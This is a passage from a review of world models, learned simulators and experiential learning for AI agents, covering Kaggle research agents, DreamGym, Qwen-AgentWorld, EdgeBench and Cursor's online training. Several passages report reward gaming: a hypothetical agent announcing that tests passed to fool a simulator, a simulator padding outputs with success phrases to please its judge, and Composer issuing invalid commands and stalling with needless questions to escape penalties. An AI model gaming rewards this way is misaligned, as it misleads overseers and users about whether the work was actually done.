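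The term "world model" covers several kinds of system, including some that write text and others that generate moving images. Yann LeCun, one of the best-known advocates of world models, defines one as something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions", as O'Brien (2026) reports in *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*.

### Predicting the result of an experiment

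In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) trained agents on machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Each agent receives a dataset and writes a program that trains a predictive model on it. The agent's score is the percentile its entry would have reached on the competition's leaderboard. Many agents can share a processor while they write, but each finished program needs its own isolated machine and processor time, so running the programs uses most of the computing resources.

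The simulator is a copy of the agent's starting model with fixed weights. It reads the competition and the program, then predicts the result without running the program.

1. The agent writes a group of solutions to one competition.
2. The simulator predicts a score for each solution.
3. For about one group in ten, the trainer also runs the programs and records their real scores.
4. The trainer uses these pairs of predicted and real scores to correct the predictions for all the other groups.
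5. It calculates advantages within each group and updates the agent, giving extra weight to the groups with real scores.

Yang and colleagues write the predicted score as

r̂ = r + b + ξ

where r is the real score, b is a systematic error and ξ is a random error that averages zero. Random errors make the updates noisier. Systematic errors, such as overrating long programs, push the agent in the wrong direction, and the team proves that they can cap its score however long it trains. (An error that is equal for every solution in a group does no harm, because the advantage subtracts the group's average.) The proof assumes that training never gets stuck at a mediocre solution, which is not true of neural networks in general.

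Step 4 fits a curve to the pairs. If programs with a predicted score of 0.8 actually score 0.5 on average, the trainer replaces 0.8 with 0.5. The curve never slopes downwards, so it can shrink an exaggerated difference but cannot rank a working program above a broken one if the simulator scored the broken one higher.

In step 5, a group with real scores gets the weight

ρ = 1 + e/e₀

and every other group gets a weight of 1. Here e is the current mean squared error of the corrected predictions, and e₀ is the same error at the end of a warm-up period. The team expects real runs to take over when the simulator cannot predict a task. But the formula only detects a simulator that has got worse since the warm-up. One that was poor from the start still gives ρ = 2, and the real runs then carry about 18% of the total weight. They would carry half only if the error grew to eight times its warm-up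 level.

The table gives average percentiles on competitions that the agents had not trained on, and the processor time for training.

| Training | 4-billion-parameter agent | 9-billion-parameter agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Real runs only | 15.2 (883 hours) | 18.8 (1,174 hours) |
| Predictions only | 12.9 (269 hours) | 16.1 (330 hours) |
| Predictions, corrected with real runs | 16.4 (286 hours) | 21.6 (349 hours) |

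Predictions alone produced about 71% of the gain from real runs and took about 30% as long. Adding the real runs without the corrections barely helped, giving 13.5 and 16.8, so most of the further improvement came from the corrections.

The corrected version's advantage over training on real runs alone is surprising, because the team's analysis treats a predicted score as at least as noisy as a real one. Perhaps the simulator gives some credit to a good program with a small bug, which would crash and score nothing in a real run. Chance may also have contributed, since averaging eight attempts per competition does not remove the variation between training runs. The saving in processor time is much too large to be chance. But every competition came with a dataset, a working sandbox and a leaderboard, so the simulator reduced the processor time needed to run environments without reducing the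 work of building them.

### Simulating every reply

To replace an interactive environment, a simulator has to produce the environment's response to each action as well as the final result. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamGym, which does this with an 8-billion-parameter model trained on existing recordings of agents at work. For each new action, the model looks up similar recorded cases, reasons about what the action would do, and writes the next state in simplified text, such as a list of the items on a web page instead of the page's code. It also decides whether the agent has succeeded, and writes variations on tasks that the agent solves only some of the time.

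These are the success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama agent trained with GRPO:

| Where the agent practised | Real steps | Online shop | Household | Realistic websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| Simulator | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| Simulator, then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

Three agents and two training algorithms gave six comparisons per environment. In the household, practice in the simulator gave worse results than real practice in all six, by 2 to 9 points. Adding a little real practice afterward worked better. Across the shop and the household, this combination beat training entirely in the real environment in nine of 12 comparisons, with a sixteenth of the real steps. The 3-point lead on realistic websites is weaker evidence than it looks, because it amounts to only five of the benchmark's 165 tasks.

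The zero in the table does not count the real recordings that the simulator learned from. Chen and colleagues also trained for one environment at a time and suggested a universal simulator as a next step.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by the developers of the Qwen models, describes one simulator for seven kinds of environment, including search engines, computer terminals, software projects and Android phones. It was trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments. In a separate test, the team trained a model with reinforcement learning to predict only terminal output. Its predictions for search and software projects also improved, by more than 11 points out of 100. This supports the idea that one network can learn to simulate many programs.

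The team's benchmark, AgentWorldBench, uses a model to compare 2,170 predicted replies with the real ones. The largest Qwen simulator scored 58.7 out of 100 and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. No model scored above 38 on search, the hardest area, because the right reply depends on facts that keep changing.

A more useful test is whether agents improve in real environments after practising in the simulator, and here the results varied.

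- For personal-assistant tasks, the team expanded a small pool of real recordings into 4,000 simulated environments. Practice in them raised an agent's score on one benchmark from 65.4 to 69.7. With an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator, the score reached only 66.7.
- For tasks that use many software tools, plain simulation lowered the score from 32.4 to 31.5. It rose to 36.1 when the simulator received detailed instructions about the hidden contents of databases, the errors to introduce and the conditions for success. The team had derived those instructions from successful attempts in real environments.
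- For web research, the simulator played a search engine in 1,000 fictional worlds, each based on a database of several hundred invented records. The agent's score on real web searches rose from 34.0 to 50.3, while practice with a live search engine gave 45.6.

In the last comparison, the team had told the simulator to leave full answers out of its search summaries, so the agent had to open pages to find them. Real summaries often contained the answer, and the agent that practised with them learned to open fewer pages. A live search engine with shortened summaries might have worked just as well, so the comparison does not show that simulated search is better practice than real search.

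The databases and detailed instructions also make simulators more like environments written as code. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) goes further by giving the simulator a reference document, or "worldbook", and a separate component that tracks the current state.

Learning to predict an environment can also improve an agent directly. After the Qwen team trained a 35-billion-parameter model only to predict an environment's replies, its success rate on a set of terminal tasks rose from 33.3% to 39.6%, without any practice at the tasks. Recordings of real environments are therefore useful as training text even if no agent practises in the simulator.

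### How errors grow and how agents exploit them

Suppose a simulator gets 99% of its replies right and its errors are independent. The share of 100-step rollouts without any error is then

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

or 37%. In a group of eight such rollouts, about five would contain a mistake. For 90% of the rollouts to be free of errors, the simulator would have to be right 99.9% of the time. Shorter tasks are more forgiving. The tool-use recordings in *Qwen-AgentWorld* average 29 turns, and at 99% accuracy about 75% of rollouts of that length would have no errors.

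In practice, a simulator's later errors depend on its earlier ones. If it invents a file in its first reply, later replies must either stay consistent with that file or contradict it. Many errors, such as a wrong timestamp, are harmless, but the worst ones change which rollout gets the reward.

Suppose an agent cannot yet solve a task, but the simulator wrongly reports success in 2% of attempts. About 15% of groups of eight attempts would then contain at least one false success. An accurate grader would leave the weights unchanged, but with the simulator, a single false success in a group gets an advantage of +0.875, and training reinforces the behavior that produced it. The agent might learn to announce that all the tests have passed, if the simulator tends to report success after such announcements.

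The Qwen team saw similar behaviour while training the simulator itself. The simulator learned to add phrases like "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions because the judging model gave them higher scores. The team's fixes included using a program to check some of the predictions exactly. DreamGym has a more basic weakness, because the same model writes the replies and decides whether the agent has succeeded, so a mistake in the replies can carry over into that decision.

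Running some attempts in the real environment is the most direct remedy, but it has to continue throughout training. As the agent changes, it tries things the simulator has never had to predict, and a check made at the start is little evidence of the simulator's accuracy on them. Yang and colleagues therefore collect new scores from the real environment at every step.

### A simulator trained on what a model explored

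Recordings of agents at work mostly cover tasks people assigned them. Induction Labs, a company, instead let a model explore a terminal on its own and trained a simulator on what it found. According to IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* (2026), this method produced up to five times more diverse states, and the resulting model outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on a terminal benchmark.

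The article says that the company used no human-supervised data "in that stage", meaning the training of the terminal simulator, but it may still have used human text in earlier stages such as pretraining. The benchmark's name, AgentWorldBench-Terminal-V2, suggests a successor to the terminal part of the Qwen team's test. If it works the same way, the result shows that the model predicts terminal output better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not that it is better at using a terminal or that agents learn well inside the simulator.

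People no longer choose the commands in this method, but the right answers still come from the terminal, a program that people wrote. A company that wanted to simulate payroll software this way would first need payroll software for the model to explore.

### Visual worlds

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, turns a written description into a scene that a user can move through in real time. The scene stays consistent for a few minutes. A three-minute session at 24 frames a second has about 4,300 frames, so even if visible errors were independent and averaged one per 4,300 frames, only 37% of these sessions would have none.

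DeepMind tested SIMA 2, an agent that follows instructions in video games, in worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent could find its way around and carry out instructions in these unfamiliar scenes. SIMA 2 is built on DeepMind's Gemini language model, and Gemini also proposed tasks and scored the attempts when the agent practised on its own. Much of the apparent learning from generated worlds therefore depends on a model trained on human text.

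Oliver Cameron of Odyssey, a company that makes visual simulators, argues that such simulators could become the main training environment for AI. In *Our Path to Superintelligence* (Cameron, 2026), he says that games and hand-built environments limit what an agent can learn because they stay the same while the agent improves. He compares them to a world in which a civilization could never discover an energy source beyond fire. A learned simulator could keep changing along with the agent.

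Cameron's main evidence is PROWL-1, a system in which agents explore games and look for situations that the simulator predicts badly. Those failures become new training data, and finding the next ones takes a more capable agent. This is a good way to repair a simulator, but the original game still determines which predictions are wrong, so the process can only make the simulator match that game more closely. He also expects agents that share a world to keep setting one another new challenges. Ordinary games already allow this, and the essay's example of agents learning to cooperate comes from StarCraft II, which people built by hand.

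Robots are the most obvious use for visual simulators, since real practice is slow and can break things. Yang and colleagues applied their method to a robot arm, though the arm was itself a conventional computer simulation. Using a model that estimates progress from images, they raised the success rate from 37.4% to 41.2%, compared with 38.3% for training on the actual outcomes alone. Video models may also be too inconsistent about space and physics to give robots useful feedback, according to 钛媒体's *World Labs收购SceniX后，李飞飞与李昀烛揭秘具身智能终局* (2026, "After World Labs' purchase of SceniX, Fei-Fei Li and Yunzhu Li on the endgame of embodied AI").

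There is little evidence that practice in visual worlds helps with coding, research or office work, and Cameron describes no experiment that tests this. The closest evidence concerns training on images rather than practice in a generated world. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted what apps and websites would display slightly better than the largest Qwen simulator did, even though the test described every screen in text. The Qwen team attributes the gap to Claude's training on images but did not test that explanation.

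### What the training data lacks

A simulator can teach skills that its recordings do not demonstrate. The agents that practised web research in fictional worlds learned to rephrase searches and combine sources, and used those skills on the real web. The invented facts helped because the agents could not answer from memory and had to search.

A learned simulator, like any source of synthetic text, cannot add information it never received. If a program dropped a command after the recordings were made, the simulator will still accept that command. An agent can then learn to rely on it, and more practice in the simulator would strengthen the mistake.

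Some replies are also too hard to predict, even when the rules are fully known. A language model imitating one of the hashing programs described earlier could easily write a code that looks right but would almost never be correct. Running the actual program is more accurate and takes less computation, so a learned simulator makes little sense for work that an ordinary computer can do quickly.

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) distinguishes models that predict one step, models that simulate many steps, and models that revise themselves when new evidence contradicts their predictions. Only the last kind can correct errors from its original data, and it needs a source of new evidence. For software, that source can be the program itself. In science, people often know only part of the mechanism, so the evidence has to come from experiments. A simulator trained on all of published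 chemistry could estimate the yield of an untried reaction, but someone would have to run the reaction to check the estimate.

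## Can a model learn from the real world instead?

Every action in the real world has a result that nobody has to program or predict. For example, a chemical reaction has a yield, and new software either works on the customer's machine or crashes. If models could learn from such results while they work, developers might need less new human text and fewer hand-built environments.

### The argument for an "era of experience"

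The best-known case for learning from the real world is *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), by David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They first argue that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the text that could still improve a strong model, and that existing text doesn't contain theorems nobody has proved yet.

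Few developers rely on imitation alone. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Dwarkesh Patel argues that imitation and reinforcement learning complement each other. Silver and Sutton's main example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, supports him. AlphaProof reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after generating 100 million formal proofs with a proof checker, but it started from about 100,000 proofs written by people.

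Silver and Sutton's next premise is that experience improves along with the agent. An agent learns less and less from a fixed dataset, but as it becomes more capable, it can reach harder problems and learn from those. This worked for AlphaProof because it could consult a proof checker millions of times. A more capable agent for drug discovery would still have to wait for clinical trials. Silver and Sutton accept this and suggest that such delays may naturally slow AI self-improvement. Greater ability also doesn't guarantee more informative experience. For example, the agents on MIT's simulated island, described earlier, spent many of their free hours drawing.

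Finally, they argue that rewards should come from measured consequences. An expert who judges a plan before anyone tries it can reward only what the expert already recognizes as good. For a user who wants to get fitter, a neural network could instead combine heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward. The user's reported satisfaction would adjust that network over time, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of learning.

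The difficulty is choosing the measurements. *Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026), a blog post that supports the general direction, objects that Silver and Sutton don't explain which observations should become rewards or how to settle conflicts between them. A fitness agent rewarded for steps has an incentive to keep an injured user walking. The user's complaints could correct this, but the system would then depend on human approval again.

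### The big world hypothesis and Oak Lab

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. They explained their reasons in a 2026 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's knowledge is always an approximation that it has to keep updating.

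A bigger model would still have this problem. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) treats an agent as a program running inside the same computer as its world, and proves that such an agent, however large, in effect faces infinitely many possible states, which it can observe only in part.

Sutton calls the industry's turn to synthetic data "a big mistake". According to The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data …*, he argues that nobody can generate data that stands in for other people's minds, and that any simulation of the physical world is tiny compared with the real one. He also argues that somebody has to decide what data to generate, which brings back the human judgement he wants to remove.

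The hypothesis implies that every simulator leaves something out, but the omissions may not matter for a particular skill. For example, the Qwen team's agents got better at searching the real web after practising in fictional worlds. According to The Next Web, Sutton's objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. His point about human judgement also applies to his own approach, since someone has to choose an experiential agent's goals.

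Within five to ten years, Oak Lab aims to build a trillion-parameter system that learns continually and runs on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites old skills, as happened when practice on household tasks made an agent worse at shopping. Sutton considers this problem "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm called continual backprop. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk about his design, describes a system in which every component keeps learning and each weight has its own learning rate. In principle, some weights could then stay stable while others change quickly.

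### Changing the weights or keeping notes

Suppose an agent refunds an order that was too old to qualify. It could write "check the order date first" in a file and read it before the next refund. Or a developer could use the mistake to update the model's weights.

A person can read a note and delete it if it is wrong, but the agent has to find the right note and fit it into its context, the text it can consider at one time. A change to the weights takes up no context and can affect everything the model does, which makes it more powerful but also harder to inspect and more likely to damage other skills.

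*Learning on the Job* (2026) tests agents that keep their weights fixed and learn through memory. They receive feedback only after a task ends. This feedback may be just a pass or fail, such as a customer confirming that a problem is solved. It may also be the full sequence of correct actions, given after a failure. *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) argues for also updating the agent itself from the rewards it receives during use, instead of waiting for people to decide when to retrain it.

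GRPO, the usual training method, learns by comparing attempts at the same task, so a single attempt would give it no training signal. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) points out that an agent can attempt a task repeatedly in a training environment, while a user typically wants the job done once and gives one reaction. The paper proposes that the agent make further attempts when it is idle. Those attempts need somewhere safe to run, which may still require building a task environment.

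### Learning during a twelve-hour task

*EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) measures how much agents improve during one long task. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimization, office work, formal mathematics and games, and agents get at least 12 hours for each. An agent can run its own tests freely and submit its work to a hidden grader, which returns scores or comments.

The team ran five models three times on each task. Averaged over all the tasks, a model's best score so far followed

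S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets how steeply the score rises. The team derives this curve by assuming that progress depends both on what the agent has already achieved, which it can build on, and on what remains to be done. If x is the share of the ceiling reached so far, then

dx/d(log t) = β · x · (1 − x)

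which is largest at x = ½. Because the curve depends on the logarithm of time, later gains take much longer. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five, scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after 12.

Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest with a typical error of less than one point. But three other S-shaped formulas fitted the data almost as well, so the good fit is only weak evidence for the theory behind the chosen formula. Individual tasks were much less regular than the average. One agent made 224 submissions while reconstructing the first detected gravitational-wave signal, and only 27 raised its best score by at least 0.1 points. The grader scored each part of the analysis separately, which showed that the largest gap was in the motion of the two black holes. The agent focused on that part and raised its score from 64 to 89 within an hour.

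A longer run also gives an agent more chances to get lucky. To check for this, the team compared one continuous 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 with six separate two-hour runs on each of 17 tasks. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, while the best of the six short runs averaged 36.1, so the agent did benefit from its experience. It kept that experience in its context and files, and its weights never changed.

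*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. This estimate is based on how much each model improved in two hours on 18 tasks where the models' first attempts scored about the same. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, improved about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. The gain cannot keep doubling for long, because scores stop at 100. Newer models may also start with more knowledge that becomes useful only after the first attempt, so the measure may not isolate learning.

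Experts helped build these tasks, and the team estimates the human effort at an average of 57 hours per task. Each task runs in a sealed container with a prepared grader. The results therefore show how well agents learn when people have arranged good feedback for them, and most workplaces don't provide such feedback.

### Learning from consequences without a score

When an agent clicks a button on a website, the next page appears, but usually without a score. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues use that page as training data.

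1. They start with recordings of experts completing tasks.
2. At each step of a recording, the agent tries several other actions and records what happens.
3. In one version, the agent trains to predict the result of each action. In the other, it uses the results to explain why the expert's action was better, and trains on the explanation.

Both versions outperformed plain imitation of the experts on all eight benchmarks, with three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The team also tested the models under conditions that differed from training, such as tool-use tasks with a missing tool. These are the scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

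| Changed conditions | Imitation | Predicting results | Explaining choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 63.3 | 78.1 | 72.7 |
| Tool use | 6.7 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Answering questions by searching | 47.4 | 49.6 | 50.7 |

The gains on household tasks were larger than they were under the original conditions, where imitation scored 80.5 and the two versions scored 85.9 and 85.2. But these tests were variations on the environments used in training, so they are not evidence that the gains transfer to unrelated ones.

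The method also needed fewer demonstrations. In an online shop, an agent that used it with an eighth of the demonstrations did better than one that imitated all of them. But applying reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained models, without any supervised training, was unstable and gave the worst results.

Trying several actions from the same point also requires an environment that can be reset to that point. A simulated shop can undo a purchase, but a real one may not.

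### Exploring before a task arrives

Agents trained only to complete tasks tend to explore too little. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) found that they often stopped exploring early or kept returning to the same few places. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) found that insufficient exploration limits their understanding of an environment more than poor recall does.

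Their remedy alternates ordinary task training with exploration training, in which the agent has no task and earns a reward of

(checkpoints found) / (checkpoints in the environment)

A checkpoint might be a room, an important object or a rule about what an action does. When the agent later gets a task, it explores first, writes a summary and reads that summary while doing the task. Agents trained this way explored more widely and completed more tasks. People must define the checkpoints for each training environment, but the agent can then explore new environments without them.

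*Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration* (2026) does not use checkpoints. During training, the reward is the amount by which an agent's own notes improve its success on later tasks, so those tasks still needed graders. Before this training, the notes did more harm than good. Afterwards, they reduced the number of steps on websites by 17% on average. A summary of the work, *Self-Generated World Knowledge*, reports a 20% performance improvement on two web-browsing benchmarks.

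### Training on what users do

Coding tools already use their customers' reactions to update weights. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain describe a model in the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

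0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should stay silent unless p is above 25%. After training, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted 28% more of those they saw, in relative terms. Multiplying the two (0.79 × 1.28) gives about 1.01, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed. The benefit was that programmers saw fewer unwanted ones.

Cursor trains Composer, a model for longer coding tasks, in a similar way. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can release an improved version as often as every five hours, after checking it on benchmarks. In a comparison with real users, edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

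Composer also learned to exploit the reward. The team had been discarding attempts that contained invalid commands, so the model learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it asked unnecessary questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to game than a benchmark because they notice when their work isn't getting done. But engineers still had to find both loopholes and change the reward.

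### Why most work is harder to learn from

Code suggestions are an unusually favourable case because mistakes do little harm and users react quickly, typically within an hour for Composer. An agent that sets a company's prices and learns from quarterly profits would need 16 years to get 64 results. Setting prices for many companies would produce results faster, but what works for one may fail for another.

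Many mistakes are also too damaging to repeat. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that real environments may not offer cheap practice that a trainer can reset. A doctor cannot give one patient eight treatments from the same starting condition and compare the results. Practising in a learned simulator first would reduce the risk, but only for the consequences the simulator predicts correctly.

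Even a clear result may not show what caused it. If profits rise after the pricing agent raises prices, the reason may be the season or a competitor's closure. The same problem occurs within a long task, where one final score doesn't show which of more than 100,000 tokens helped or hurt. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserts a short hint at a particular point in a recorded attempt and trains the model towards what it would have done with the hint, according to pueding's *Cursor Composer 2.5*.

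Privacy limits what developers can collect. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that training servers usually cannot access the systems where users work, and that the available feedback is often text, such as an error message, instead of a score. It proposes learning from records of that text. But the records may contain private code or medical details, and a model trained on them might reveal those details to another customer. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, the start-up Engram favours a separate model for each company. This would reduce the risk but prevent companies from benefiting from one another's experience.

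Users' approval, the easiest signal to collect, is a poor measure of success. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that optimizing its coding assistant for accepted suggestions could favour many short, simple ones. GitHub now also counts how many accepted characters remain in the code, but this would still reward a security flaw that nobody noticed. Unspoken reactions are even harder to interpret, because a user who stops replying may be satisfied or may have given up. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) warns that such signals need interpretation before a model can learn from them, and that optimizing a stand-in for the real goal eventually makes the outcome worse.

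### What people still contribute

When developers train a model on product use, they don't have to pay environment builders for each task, because customers write the request, provide the software project and react to the result as part of their own work. Cursor's engineers consider the user the hardest part of a coding environment to simulate, and live training avoids that problem by using real people.

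Engineers still decide which reactions count as success and whether a new version is safe to release. For an agent that gives medical advice, doctors would also have to decide what it may try on a patient. Stricter limits would prevent more harm but leave the agent less to learn from.
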